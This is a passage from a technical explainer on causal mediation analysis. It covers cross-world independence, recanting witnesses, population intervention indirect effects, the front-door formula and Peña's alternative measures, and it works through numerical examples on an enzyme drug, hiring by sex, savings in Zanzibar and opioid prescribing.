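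In a hypothetical example from Andrews and Didelez, knee replacement (X) may improve quality of life (Y) by increasing walking speed (M). A gene damages the knee joint in later life and also makes surgical scars heal badly. Among people who don't have surgery, the gene slows walking but causes no scarring. Among people who do, it causes scarring but can't slow walking, because the joint is now artificial. So the gene doesn't confound walking speed and quality of life within either group. But people who would walk slowly without surgery tend to be those who would scar badly with it, which violates cross-world independence.

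Pearl's framework accounts for this by treating the gene as a common cause of M and Y. The gene then appears in both u and v, and a correct graph would include it. That seems right, but it doesn't help a researcher who doesn't know about the gene. If they randomized walking speed as well as surgery, the results would match those from only observing walking speed, and they would take this as evidence that they had missed no confounder. They would need to know the biology to see the mistake.

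Nobody has found a gene with exactly these properties. Andrews and Didelez simulated about 330,000 versions of the example, with effects of a size they considered plausible. When the outcome was yes or no, the mediation formula was off by at most 0.04. That can still be a large error for a small effect. In one case, the true natural direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017. For a continuous quality-of-life score, the error reached 3.3 points, in a model where surgery itself could shift the score by up to 10. These results seem to be a reason to think hard about the assumption in each application, rather than to give up on natural effects.

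Naimi and colleagues object, more basically, that natural effects are of no use for policy. Women on hormone replacement therapy see doctors more often, so they get more mammograms, which detect more breast cancer. The natural indirect effect seems to measure how much of the therapy's apparent effect on cancer comes from this extra screening. Naimi and colleagues argue that no one could give women who aren't on the therapy precisely the screening each of them would have had on it. They recommend controlled direct effects, which correspond to policies such as screening everyone.

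This is too strong as a general claim. If the extra mammograms come entirely from a fixed schedule of check-ups, a health service could put other women on the same schedule. Pearl's own example is a nicotine-free cigarette. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that nothing else in cigarettes affects blood pressure. The natural direct effect of smoking is then the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes, and a trial of them could prove the estimate wrong. Robins and Richardson show that if these suppositions are true, and nothing else confounds the effects of nicotine and the rest of the cigarette, the mediation formula follows from assumptions about single treatments alone. Naimi and colleagues accept that adding variables in this way can give a natural effect a practical meaning, but say that it then becomes a controlled effect of the added variable.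 That disagreement is partly about names, but there is still the question of whether a researcher who can't describe such an intervention should report a natural effect at all.

Robins and Richardson don't take the strictest position. They observe that many experiments on ordinary causal effects are also impossible or unethical, and that experiments rest on untestable assumptions of their own. Didelez (2026) presents a framework in which cross-world quantities can't be expressed. In *Does causal mediation analysis need to have an interventionist interpretation?*, a workshop participant recalls suggesting that such demands would make statisticians unpopular with scientists, to which Richardson replied, roughly, that being popular wasn't part of his academic training.

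### The recanting witness

Both sides agree that natural effects are in trouble when the treatment affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. In the headache example, with aspirin as the mediator M, headaches (L) are such a cause. For the natural direct effect, we need recovery on the drug with aspirin use as it would have been without the drug. Written out in full, this is

Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(0)))

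The headache appears twice, because recovery depends on the headache the patient would have on the drug, while aspirin use depends on the headache they would have without it. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) studied this problem in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. A variable in L's position is called a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their account.

Measuring headaches doesn't solve the problem. Suppose, for example, that half of patients have a headache whether or not they take the drug, and that 80 percent of patients with a headache take aspirin, compared with 20 percent of those without one. Among patients on the drug, 10 percent of those with a headache who don't take aspirin recover, compared with 50 percent of everyone else.

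Perhaps the same people get headaches with or without the drug. If all patients took the drug but used aspirin as they would have without it, 10 percent would have a headache and no aspirin, and the recovery rate would be 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.46. Or perhaps the drug cures everyone who had a headache and gives one to everyone who didn't. Then the people with headaches on the drug would rarely have taken aspirin without it, so 40 percent of all patients would have a headache and no aspirin, and the recovery rate would be 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.34.

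A trial would give identical data in both cases, because it measures how many people have headaches with and without the drug, but not whether they are the same people. Randomizing headaches and aspirin as well wouldn't help. Cross-world independence fails because L(1) and L(0) depend on the same personal characteristics, and comparing people with the same observed headache status fixes only one of them. For the same reason, the effect along the headache-and-aspirin path can't be estimated either.

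We can still get an answer by making extra assumptions. In a linear model, the drug changes everyone's headache by the same amount, so knowing L(1) tells us L(0). More generally, it is enough that L(1) is a known function of L(0), as when the drug never changes how patients rank by headache severity. Assuming instead that L(1) and L(0) are independent would give a recovery rate of 0.40 in the example above. Robins and Richardson advise against adopting such assumptions just to get a result, since they lead to different answers and we can't use the data to choose between them.

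It is often better to estimate a different effect. Controlled direct effects can still be estimated, and so can the natural effects with headache as the mediator, since aspirin is then just one of the ways that headaches affect recovery. But treatments commonly affect several things on the way to a mediator, and *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes this as a limit on the practical use of natural effects.

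### A hidden cause of treatment and outcome

Outside a randomized trial, treatment and outcome may also share a hidden cause. For example, suppose patients choose whether to take the enzyme drug and nobody records their diet.

Let U be 1 for a good diet and 0 for a poor one, with half the population in each group. Of the people who eat well, 80 percent take the drug, compared with 20 percent of the others. When the enzyme is present, a good diet raises the chance of recovery by 0.15 and a poor one lowers it by 0.15. Diet has no effect on recovery when the enzyme is absent, and no effect on whether the enzyme is present.

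The two adjustments cancel out over the whole population, so the true effects are the same as before: 0.46 in total, 0.32 direct and 0.035 indirect. But the people who take the drug are not a cross-section of the population. Half of all patients take it, and 80 percent of those have a good diet. Among those who don't take it, only 20 percent do. The observed recovery rates with the enzyme are therefore

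treated: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.89

untreated: 0.20 × 0.45 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.21

instead of 0.80 and 0.30. The rates without the enzyme are still 0.40 and 0.20, and the enzyme is still present in 75 percent of treated and 40 percent of untreated patients. Someone who knows nothing about diet would put these figures into the mediation formula and get the following.

| Effect | Calculation from observed data | Estimate | Truth |
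|---|---|---|---|
| Total | (0.75 × 0.89 + 0.25 × 0.40) − (0.40 × 0.21 + 0.60 × 0.20) | 0.5635 | 0.46 |
| Natural direct | 0.60 × (0.40 − 0.20) + 0.40 × (0.89 − 0.21) | 0.392 | 0.32 |
| Natural indirect | (0.75 − 0.40) × (0.21 − 0.20) | 0.0035 | 0.035 |
| Total indirect | (0.75 − 0.40) × (0.89 − 0.40) | 0.1715 | 0.14 |

The estimated total and natural direct effects are a little over a fifth too large, while the estimated natural indirect effect is only a tenth of its true size. The estimate of the drug's effect on the enzyme, 0.35, is correct because diet doesn't confound that relationship. The error in the indirect effect comes from the estimate of the enzyme's effect on untreated patients. With a good diet, the enzyme raises their recovery rate from 0.20 to 0.45, but with a poor diet it lowers it from 0.20 to 0.15. The average gain over the whole population is 0.10, but most untreated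 patients have a poor diet, so the gain observed among them is only 0.20 × 0.25 − 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.01.

Slightly stronger confounding would reverse the sign of the estimate. If 90 percent of people with a good diet took the drug and 10 percent of the others did, the formula would give a natural indirect effect of −0.007. The estimate of the total indirect effect is wrong in the opposite direction, because most treated patients have a good diet and the enzyme helps them more than it helps the average person.

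If researchers had recorded diet, they could have applied the formula to each group separately. The natural indirect effect is 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875 with a good diet and 0.35 × (−0.05) = −0.0175 with a poor one. The average of the two is 0.035, which is correct. A randomized trial would also give the right answer here.

Without either, more data can't help. A second drug with no hidden common cause could produce exactly the same data on X, M and Y. This would happen if half of patients took it, it affected the enzyme in the same way as the first drug, and the true recovery rates were 0.89 with the enzyme and 0.40 without it for treated patients, and 0.21 with it and 0.20 without it for untreated patients. The correct natural indirect effect is 0.0035 for the second drug and ten times as large for the first, so no method that uses only these three variables can recover both. Some other measures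 of the indirect effect can still be estimated under this kind of confounding.

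## Can the indirect effect be recovered when treatment and outcome share a hidden cause?

With diet as a hidden common cause, we couldn't tell how people who chose the enzyme drug would have done without it, and the natural indirect effect depends partly on that. One alternative is to define an indirect effect that doesn't require changing anyone's treatment.

### Leaving each unit's treatment alone

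The idea starts with *Population intervention models in causal inference* (Hubbard and van der Laan, 2008), which compares the actual population with the same population under a hypothetical intervention. The population intervention effect is the mean of Y − Y(x*). If X is smoking and x* is not smoking, this is the current rate of disease minus the rate if nobody had smoked. The total effect would instead use the rate if everybody had smoked, which is not a scenario any health department wants to bring about. The intervention doesn't affect people who already have x*, so for a treatment with two values, the population intervention effect is the average effect on treated people multiplied by their share of the population.

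Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues (2020), in *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects*, split this effect in two by changing the mediator first and the treatment second:

population intervention indirect effect = mean of Y − Y(X, M(x*))

population intervention direct effect = mean of Y(X, M(x*)) − Y(x*)

Here X, with no value filled in, is the treatment the unit actually had. In the enzyme example, the indirect effect compares recovery now with recovery if the same people took the drug but everyone's enzyme were as it would be without the drug. This would happen if the manufacturer removed the drug's stimulation of the enzyme and nobody changed their mind about taking it. The effect equals the total indirect effect for people on the drug and is zero for everyone else.

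The order of the two changes matters. If we changed the treatment first, the indirect part would be the mean of Y(x*, M) − Y(x*), and we would again need to know how people on the drug would have done without it. Fulcher and colleagues point out that this alternative is not robust to a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome.

### Deriving the formula

The mean of Y is simply the observed mean, so the only difficulty is the mean of Y(X, M(x*)). We begin by sorting people by the treatment they actually had, x′, and by the mediator value they would have under x*:

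E[Y(X, M(x*))] = Σₓ′ Σₘ E[Y(x′, m) | X = x′, M(x*) = m] × P(M(x*) = m | X = x′) × P(X = x′)

This needs no causal assumption. If nothing confounds treatment and mediator, then people with different treatments would have had the same distribution of mediator values under x*, and we can observe that distribution in the people who did have x*:

P(M(x*) = m | X = x′) = P(M(x*) = m | X = x*) = P(M = m | X = x*)

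For the outcome, we need cross-world independence among people who had the same treatment:

E[Y(x′, m) | X = x′, M(x*) = m] = E[Y(x′, m) | X = x′]

Finally, if nothing confounds mediator and outcome among people with the same treatment, then

E[Y(x′, m) | X = x′] = E[Y(x′, m) | X = x′, M = m] = E[Y | X = x′, M = m]

where the last equality is consistency. Putting these together gives

E[Y(X, M(x*))] = Σₘ P(M = m | X = x*) × Σₓ′ E[Y | X = x′, M = m] × P(X = x′)

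With measured covariates, we do this within each group of similar people and average the results.

The mediation formula also required replacing the mean outcome if everybody had treatment x with the mean outcome among people who actually had x. Diet makes that replacement invalid. We don't need it here, because we only consider people's outcomes under the treatment they actually had.

### The enzyme drug again

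In the confounded enzyme data, half of all patients take the drug. Of those who take it, 89 percent recover if they have the enzyme, and 40 percent if they don't. Since 75 percent of them have the enzyme, their overall recovery rate is 0.7675. If only 40 percent had it, as would be the case without the drug, their rate would be 0.40 × 0.89 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.596. People not on the drug already have the enzyme at the untreated level, so their recovery rate wouldn't change.

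| | On the drug | Not on the drug | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate now | 0.7675 | 0.204 | 0.48575 |
| Recovery rate with enzyme as if untreated | 0.596 | 0.204 | 0.40 |
| Difference | 0.1715 | 0 | 0.08575 |

The population intervention indirect effect is therefore 0.48575 − 0.40 = 0.08575. We invented this population, so we can check the answer using everyone's diet. With the enzyme at its untreated level, people on the drug would recover at a rate of 0.62 if they ate well and 0.50 if they ate badly. Since 80 percent of them eat well, their overall rate would be 0.80 × 0.62 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.596, which matches the result from the formula, which used no information about diet.

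Among the people who take the drug, the total indirect effect is 0.1715, the figure that appeared earlier as a wrong estimate of the whole population's 0.14. The enzyme helps these people more than average because they eat better than average.

The hidden cause is therefore still part of what we are measuring. If a coin flip decided who took the drug, the population intervention indirect effect would be half of 0.14, or 0.07. It is larger here because the people who benefit most from the enzyme are also the most likely to choose the drug. The measure describes the population with people's current choices about the drug, so it would be a poor guide to what would happen if doctors gave the drug to everyone.

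The direct part still can't be recovered from the data. It equals 0.40 minus the recovery rate if nobody took the drug. That rate is really 0.24, so the direct effect is 0.16, but using the observed rate among people not on the drug, 0.204, would give 0.196. More data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the second drug described earlier produces the same data without any hidden common cause. It has the same indirect effect, 0.08575, but its direct effect really is 0.196. For the same reason, we can't tell from the data what share of the population intervention effect passes through the enzyme. It is 35 percent for the first drug and 30 percent for the second.

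The hidden cause also must not affect the mediator. Suppose a good diet raised the chance of having the enzyme by ten percentage points, with or without the drug, and a poor diet lowered it by ten. The true indirect effect would still be 0.08575, because the drug would still raise everyone's chance by 35 points. But diet would partly explain why people on the drug had the enzyme more often, and the formula would give 0.118, more than a third too high.

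### The front-door formula

Pearl (1995) had already derived the formula for E[Y(X, M(x*))] in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, but for a different purpose. He used it to find the total effect of a treatment that shares a hidden cause with the outcome. In his example, X is smoking, M is the tar in a person's lungs and Y is lung cancer. The hidden cause is a gene that makes people crave nicotine and also gives them cancer.

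Pearl assumes that smoking causes cancer only through tar. If the gene has no effect on tar except by making people smoke, then comparing smokers with nonsmokers gives the effect of smoking on tar. The relationship between tar and cancer is confounded, because people with the gene smoke more and so have more tar. But we can remove this confounding by comparing people with the same smoking status. Chaining the two effects together gives the front-door formula:

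E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σₘ P(M = m | X = x) × Σₓ′ E[Y | X = x′, M = m] × P(X = x′)

The textbook chapter *The Effects of Interventions* gives a deliberately unrealistic example with 400,000 smokers and 400,000 nonsmokers. About 15 percent of the smokers have lung cancer, compared with about 90 percent of the nonsmokers, so smoking appears to protect against cancer. But 95 percent of smokers have tar deposits, compared with 5 percent of nonsmokers, and in both groups cancer is five percentage points more common among people with tar. Smoking therefore raises the risk of tar by 90 percentage points, and tar raises the risk of cancer by 5. The front-door formula multiplies these two effects, which gives a 4.5-point increase in cancer risk from smoking. The large difference in the raw cancer rates comes from the hidden gene that affects both smoking and cancer.

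All of this assumes there is no direct effect. If smoking also damaged the lungs other than through tar, the 4.5 points would leave that damage out. For the enzyme drug, the front-door formula gives 0.4875 with the drug and 0.40 without it, a difference of 0.0875, while the true total effect is 0.46. The 0.0875 is instead the change in recovery if everyone's enzyme went from its untreated to its treated level while each person kept their own treatment.

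Fulcher and colleagues call their conditions the "generalized front-door criterion" because they lead to the same formula as Pearl's but allow a direct effect. In *Causal effects of intervening variables in settings with unmeasured confounding*, Wen, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) object to the name. Pearl's original result needs no cross-world assumption, because if the treatment has no direct effect, Y(x, m) is the same for every x and there is only one world to consider. Fulcher and colleagues drop the assumption of no direct effect but add a cross-world assumption, so neither set of conditions contains the other.

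Allowing a direct effect requires the added assumption, and whether that is a drawback depends on the older dispute over cross-world independence. It is a drawback for anyone who shares Robins and Richardson's doubts about cross-world independence, but not for anyone who accepts Pearl's defense of it.

Dropping cross-world independence can greatly widen the range of possible effects. If we drop it for the confounded enzyme drug and keep every other assumption, the recovery rate for people on the drug, which was 0.596 under the assumption, could be anything from 0.29 to 0.80, depending on whether those who would have the enzyme anyway are the ones who need it. This puts the population intervention indirect effect between −0.016 and 0.239. We also still can't estimate the effect if there is a recanting witness.

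### Estimating it from real data

With few variables, applying the formula takes only simple arithmetic. With many covariates or a continuous mediator, researchers have to fit statistical models, which may be wrong. Fulcher and colleagues consider three models, all of which can include covariates: one for the mediator given the treatment, one for the outcome given the treatment and mediator, and one for the treatment itself.

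One estimator uses only the mediator model. It averages the observed outcomes, weighting each person by how common their mediator value is under x* relative to how common it is under the treatment they had. In the enzyme data, people on the drug who have the enzyme get a weight of 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53, and those on the drug who lack it get 0.60/0.25, or 2.4. Everyone else gets a weight of 1. The weighted average is 0.40, as before. Another estimator uses only the outcome and treatment models. It takes the mediator values of people who actually had x* and predicts the average outcome if the whole population had those values but kept their own treatments.

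Fulcher and colleagues combine these into a doubly robust estimator, which approaches the true value in large samples if either the mediator model is correct or the outcome and treatment models are both correct. This protects against badly chosen models, but not against a hidden cause that affects the mediator or a failure of cross-world independence.

Fulcher and colleagues tested the estimators on 10,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 units each, with a true indirect effect of about −4.6. One of the three covariates affected only treatment and outcome, so leaving it out created the kind of confounding that the method is supposed to handle. Omitting it barely changed the average estimates. Maximum likelihood, which here means fitting the mediator and outcome models and putting the results into the formula, gave an average of −4.61 with the covariate and −4.59 without it. In both cases, its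 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value 95 percent of the time.

The simulations add little to the case for the new measure, which rests on its derivation, because the ordinary mediation formula would also have given the right indirect effects. The omitted covariate had only a small effect on treatment and added the same amount to the outcome at every value of the mediator, so leaving it out didn't change the estimated effect of the mediator. Fulcher and colleagues mention a result of their own that explains why. The total indirect effect can still be recovered when treatment and outcome share a hidden cause, as long as that cause doesn't interact with the mediator. The mediation formula went wrong in the diet example because diet does interact with the enzyme.

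They are more informative about wrong models. When the outcome model left out the interaction between treatment and mediator, and the treatment model left out some covariates, maximum likelihood gave −3.17 and its intervals contained the truth only 23 percent of the time. When the mediator model left out a covariate, maximum likelihood gave −8.64, nearly double the true value. The doubly robust estimates were −4.58 and −4.60. (The simulations did not cover the case where everything is wrong at once, which is unfortunately common.)

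### Savings advice in Zanzibar

Fulcher and colleagues applied the method to Safer Deliveries, a program in Zanzibar that encouraged women to give birth in health facilities. Community health workers visited pregnant women and entered their details into an app, which classed each woman as low, medium or high risk and recommended an amount to save for the delivery. High-risk women were supposed to go to one of only four referral hospitals, so the recommended amount was higher for them on average.

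The treatment is being in the high-risk category, the mediator is the recommended amount, and the outcome is what the woman had saved by the birth. Poverty and attitudes to health care might affect both risk and savings, and the program recorded little about either. But the app calculated the recommendation from the risk category and the distance to the right facility, so there was less reason to worry about hidden causes of the mediator. This makes it a good application but not a perfect one, because the analysis adjusted for district but not for distance within a district, and women in remote villages may well find it harder to save.

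The 4,102 women in the study, of whom 738 were high risk, had saved $14.09 on average. The population intervention indirect effect is the difference between this average and what it would have been if every woman had received the recommendation for low- or medium-risk women.

| Estimator | Models used | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Mediator, outcome | $0.22 | $0.15 to $0.30 |
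| Prediction | Outcome, treatment | $0.22 | $0.13 to $0.31 |
| Weighting | Mediator | $0.02 | −$0.20 to $0.23 |
| Doubly robust | All three | $0.14 | −$0.03 to $0.32 |

These amounts are small partly because they are averages over all the women, and the recommendation would change only for the 18 percent who are at high risk. An average of $0.22 over all the women is about $1.22 per high-risk woman, and $0.14 is about $0.78.

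Fulcher and colleagues found no significant difference between the doubly robust estimate and any of the other three, and concluded that there was evidence of an effect. The data are compatible with a small positive effect, but that conclusion seems too strong. With intervals this wide, the test could easily miss a real difference between the estimates. The two estimates whose intervals exclude zero both rely on the same outcome model, which has no interaction between risk category and recommended savings. Leaving out an interaction is one of the mistakes that made maximum likelihood inaccurate in the simulations. The doubly robust estimate was meant to protect against this mistake, and its interval includes zero.

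### Intervening variables

Wen and colleagues' deeper objection, beyond the one about the name, is also raised by critics of natural effects. They ask how a quantity could justify a decision if no experiment on X, M and Y can produce it.

Their example concerns chronic pain (X), opioid prescriptions (M) and death (Y). Pain can shorten lives through stress as well as opioids, and it probably shares unrecorded social and psychological causes with early death. It is also unclear what it would mean to set someone's chronic pain to "absent", since it resists treatment. Opioid policymakers don't need to do that, though, because they can change how doctors respond to pain. Guidelines from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggest that chronic pain should no longer determine who gets opioids.

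Wen and colleagues therefore add a variable to the graph, the doctor's perception of the patient's pain. They call it an intervening variable because it lies between the treatment and the outcome and somebody could intervene on it. They assume that in the existing data, the doctor's perception always matches the patient's actual pain. Under the new policy, doctors would prescribe as though the patient had no chronic pain, but the patient's actual pain would stay the same.

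To predict the result, we need to assume that pain affects prescriptions only through the doctor's perception, and that this perception affects survival only through prescriptions. We also need to measure the common causes of pain and prescriptions, and of prescriptions and death. A patient in pain would then get opioids as often as a similar patient without pain does now, and would die at the same rate as similar patients in pain who have the same prescription. We can observe both rates, and combining them gives the front-door formula. We never need to know what would have happened to the same person in two different worlds.

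A trial could check the prediction by training some doctors in the new policy and not others. The same idea works for the enzyme drug if a manufacturer can remove the ingredient that stimulates the enzyme. Then 0.40 is the recovery rate we should see if everyone now on the drug switched to the new version. In Zanzibar, the programmers could have made the app calculate every woman's savings as though she were not at high risk. Wen and colleagues think that researchers who report the population intervention indirect effect usually want to know about an intervention of this kind. That seems right for these three cases. The reinterpretation doesn't help when nobody can say which part of a treatment acts on the mediator.

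The new reading can also handle some recanting witnesses. Suppose chronic pain makes people depressed, which leads them to take antidepressants, and antidepressants affect both opioid prescriptions and survival. For the population intervention indirect effect, we would need each patient's antidepressant use both with and without pain, but under the new prescribing policy we need only their actual use. This is because the patient is still in pain and still takes the antidepressants, and the doctor takes them into account as before.

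Wen and colleagues applied this to 12,037 people from a US national health survey, about 16 percent of whom had chronic pain. Their main estimate was that the policy would lower the five-year death rate by 0.25 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.40). Over three years the estimate was 0.22 (−0.33 to 0.82). It is odd that the three-year interval is so much wider, since fewer people had died by then. As in Zanzibar, the effect falls on a minority, so 0.25 points overall would be about 1.6 points among people with chronic pain. But a weighting estimator gave −0.03 over five years (−0.55 to 0.49), so this result also depends on the choice of model. It also depends on doctors' perceptions matching the pain that patients reported, because the survey did not record those perceptions.

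Guo, Benkeser and Nabi (2023), in *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model*, point out that the front-door formula now has three causal interpretations. It gives the mean outcome under x* if there is no direct effect, the mean of Y(X, M(x*)) under cross-world independence, and the mean outcome under an intervention on an intervening variable. Because the formula gives the same number in each case, a method that estimates it well is useful under any of the three interpretations.

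### Better estimators

The doubly robust estimator can give impossible answers. Wen and colleagues simulated a rare outcome with a true probability of 1.44 percent. In samples of 100 people, the estimator gave a negative probability in 90 of 1,000 datasets, even with roughly correct models. In samples of 500, this happened five times.

The new estimator keeps its estimate within the range of possible outcomes by treating the two groups separately. For people who already have x*, the mean outcome comes directly from the data. Only the others need a prediction, which the method keeps within the possible range. The weighted average of the two means therefore also falls within that range. For the enzyme drug, it is 0.50 × 0.204 + 0.50 × 0.596 = 0.40. The new estimator requires four models instead of three, but it works under any of three combinations of correct models, compared with two for the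 earlier estimator.

The original estimator also requires a model of the mediator's whole distribution, which is hard to build when the mediator is continuous, such as an amount of money, and nearly impossible when there are a dozen mediators. Wen and colleagues avoid this by modeling each person's probability of treatment given their mediator value. Guo and colleagues develop several estimators that also avoid modeling the mediator's distribution, and they work out when these estimators still give valid confidence intervals if machine learning replaces hand-written equations.

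Guo and colleagues also develop tests of the front-door assumptions. Data on X, M and Y alone can't refute these assumptions, so the tests use an additional variable that is measured before treatment, is associated with the treatment, and has no direct effect on the outcome. If the front-door assumptions also hold, the data must satisfy a certain independence relation. A failed test shows that a front-door assumption is wrong or that the additional variable doesn't meet its requirements.

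None of these estimators works when the hidden cause also affects the mediator, as when diet changed people's enzyme levels. *Proximal Inference for Indirect and Intervening Effects in Population Interventions* (2025) addresses this problem with proximal inference, which uses measured proxies for the hidden cause. For example, a blood test might serve as a proxy for diet. The method replaces the assumption that diet has no effect on the enzyme with assumptions about how the proxies relate to diet, treatment, mediator and outcome.

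## Can an indirect effect be defined without a reference value?

Natural effects require a reference value even when the choice is arbitrary, as it is with an applicant's sex. Peña's *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* proposes a pair of measures that don't require one.

### A ban on asking about sex

Pearl imagined a law that forbids employers from asking applicants about their sex. If employers have no other clue to an applicant's sex, any remaining difference between the hiring rates of men and women must come through qualifications. He suggested that policymakers could use the natural indirect effect to predict this difference before passing the law.

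Peña objects that the formula doesn't describe such a law. With men as the reference, the natural indirect effect is the mean of Y(man, M(woman)) − Y(man). The direct path carries the value "man" in both terms, so the formula describes employers who think every applicant is a man, rather than employers who don't know whether an applicant is a man or a woman.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women are qualified. Employers hire at the following rates.

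| | Unqualified | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Women | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Employers therefore hire 56 percent of men and 22 percent of women, a gap of 34 points. If they treated everyone as they now treat men, they would hire 56 percent of men and 44 percent of women, a gap of 12 points. If they treated everyone as they now treat women, the rates would be 28 and 22 percent, a gap of 6 points. The size of the natural indirect effect is 12 or 6 points depending on which sex we call x*, and the law gives no reason to prefer either. The first scenario also has a practical problem, because it would raise the share of all applicants hired from 39 to 50 percent, and employers may not have the jobs for that.

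### Reversing an arrow

To remove the reference value from the direct path, Peña inserts an unmeasured variable, B, into that path. In the hiring example, B could be the employer's belief about the applicant's sex. The graph then has two paths, X → M → Y and X → B → Y.

He then reverses the arrow from X to B. The new graph fits exactly the same probability distributions as the old one, so no amount of data on these four variables could favor either. But in the new graph, changing X has no effect on B, and the only way for X to affect Y is through M. B has become a common cause of X and Y, like the gene that makes people smoke and also gives them cancer. The front-door formula therefore gives the total effect of X in the new graph, and Peña takes this as the indirect effect in the old one:

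indirect effect = Σₘ (P(M = m | X = x) − P(M = m | X = x*)) × Σₓ′ E[Y | X = x′, M = m] × P(X = x′)

The first factor is the treatment's effect on the mediator, as in the mediation formula. The second factor averages over the treatments people actually have, whereas the natural indirect effect uses outcomes under x* alone. In the hiring example, being qualified raises the hiring rate by 60 points for men and 30 for women, an average of 45. Women are 20 points less likely to be qualified, so the indirect effect is a gap of 0.20 × 0.45, or 9 points.

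The direct effect is

direct effect = Σₘ (E[Y | X = x, M = m] − E[Y | X = x*, M = m]) × P(M = m)

This is the natural direct effect, except that it weights the mediator's values by how common they are in the whole population rather than among people with x*. We can also get it by reversing the arrow from X to M, which makes the mediator an ordinary confounder that the formula adjusts for. In the hiring example, the direct effect is a gap of 25 points.

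The letters x and x* still appear in both formulas, but only to give the direction of the change. Swapping them reverses the sign of each effect without changing its size, which is not true of the natural effects when treatment and mediator interact.

### Does equal fit make the new graph right?

Two graphs can fit the same data but imply different effects of an intervention. For example, data on rain and umbrellas fit an arrow in either direction, but handing out umbrellas doesn't make it rain. Here the reversed arrow would mean that an employer's belief about an applicant's sex determines the applicant's sex. An experiment would quickly refute this, because changing the sex on an application form changes the employer's belief without changing the applicant's sex.

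We also can't use fit to decide which arrow to reverse. In the hiring example, the effect of sex on hiring is 34 points in the original graph, 9 if we reverse the arrow to B, and 25 if we reverse the arrow to M. All three graphs fit the data equally well, so the argument from equal fit doesn't show that 9 points is the effect of anything in the real world. At most, the argument is a convenient way to find the formula.

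A better justification for the formula keeps every arrow in its original direction. Suppose employers are always told an applicant's sex, but someone shuffles this information among applicants before it reaches them. Each applicant then has a 50 percent chance of being presented as a man. Employers would hire 60 percent of qualified applicants and 15 percent of unqualified ones. That comes to 42 percent of men and 33 percent of women, a gap of 9 points. Researchers could run this experiment if employers learned an applicant's sex only from a form. Its result involves no pair of counterfactuals from different worlds. Shuffling also changes total hiring much less, from 39 percent of applicants to 37.5 percent.

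Shuffling the information about applicants' sex still differs from banning it, because employers will act on false information but have to decide what to do when they receive none. Under a ban, they might fill the same number of jobs entirely from qualified applicants, hiring 78 percent of them. The remaining gap would then be 0.20 × 0.78, or 15.6 points, larger than any of the three predictions. Peña is right that the natural indirect effect doesn't describe the ban, but his own measure describes it only if employers who don't know an applicant's sex behave like the average of employers who do.

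### The share treated

In the enzyme example, let p be the share of patients who take the drug, and assume for now that there is no hidden common cause. The drug raises the chance of having the enzyme by 0.35. The enzyme raises the recovery rate by 0.10 in untreated patients and by 0.40 in treated ones. The indirect effect is therefore

0.35 × ((1 − p) × 0.10 + p × 0.40) = 0.035 + 0.105p

For the direct effect, we need to know how common the enzyme is overall, which is 0.40 + 0.35p. The drug raises the recovery rate by 0.20 without the enzyme and by 0.50 with it, so the direct effect is

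0.20 + 0.30 × (0.40 + 0.35p) = 0.32 + 0.105p

The constants 0.035 and 0.32 are the natural indirect and direct effects, and 0.105 is the mediated interaction. This is no coincidence. If we split the sum over x′ in the formula for the indirect effect into its two parts, the untreated share of the population contributes the natural indirect effect and the treated share contributes the total indirect effect:

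indirect effect = (1 − p) × NIE(x* → x) + p × total indirect effect

The total indirect effect is the natural indirect effect of the reverse change with its sign flipped, so this is a weighted average of the same effect measured from each of the two reference values. The direct effect works in the same way. Because P(M = m) is itself a mixture of the mediator's distributions among untreated and treated people,

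direct effect = (1 − p) × NDE(x* → x) − p × NDE(x → x*)

For the enzyme drug, the natural direct effect is 0.32 when the reference value is no drug. When the reference value is taking the drug, the effect is 0.425, because withdrawing the drug while keeping the enzyme at its treated level would lower the recovery rate from 0.70 to 0.275.

In effect, each person's actual treatment serves as their own reference value. This suits the discrimination case rather well, because the court's criterion also starts from the employee's actual race or sex. In the hiring example, men would lose 28 points if employers treated them as women, and women would gain 22 if employers treated them as men. The direct effect is the average of these, 25 points.

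The drawback is that the results now depend on how many people take the drug. The total effect is 0.46 in every row of the following table.

| Share treated | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.0455 | 0.3305 | 0.376 |
| 50 percent | 0.0875 | 0.3725 | 0.46 |
| Two thirds | 0.105 | 0.39 | 0.495 |
| 90 percent | 0.1295 | 0.4145 | 0.544 |

The two effects add up to the total effect only when exactly half the population has each treatment, because each includes a share p of the mediated interaction and the total effect includes it once.

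In an observational study, p reflects how treatment is actually used, but in a trial the researchers choose it. One team might give the drug to half its patients and another to two thirds, a common choice when researchers want to learn more about side effects. With the same drug and the same kind of patient, the first team would report an indirect effect of 0.0875 and the second 0.105. Pearl's measure would be 0.035 in both trials. Readers can also see the reference value in the results, while the share treated is easy to overlook.

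Because the indirect effect is an average, it can also hide harm that the treatment does to some people. Peña's 2024 version of the paper introduces indirect benefit and indirect harm, which come through the mediator. An indirect effect of 0.0875 could mean that the additional enzyme cures 8.75 percent of patients and harms nobody, or that it cures 15 percent and prevents the recovery of 6.25 percent.

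### Adding a hidden common cause

Peña says his measures can partially handle unmeasured treatment-outcome confounding. The confounded version of the enzyme example, in which people with a good diet are more likely to take the drug, shows which part they handle. With half of the patients on the drug, the enzyme appears to raise the recovery rate by 0.01 in untreated patients and 0.49 in treated ones. The drug appears to raise the rate by 0.20 without the enzyme and 0.68 with it.

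| | Calculation from observed data | Estimate | Without confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect | 0.35 × (0.50 × 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.49) | 0.0875 | 0.0875 |
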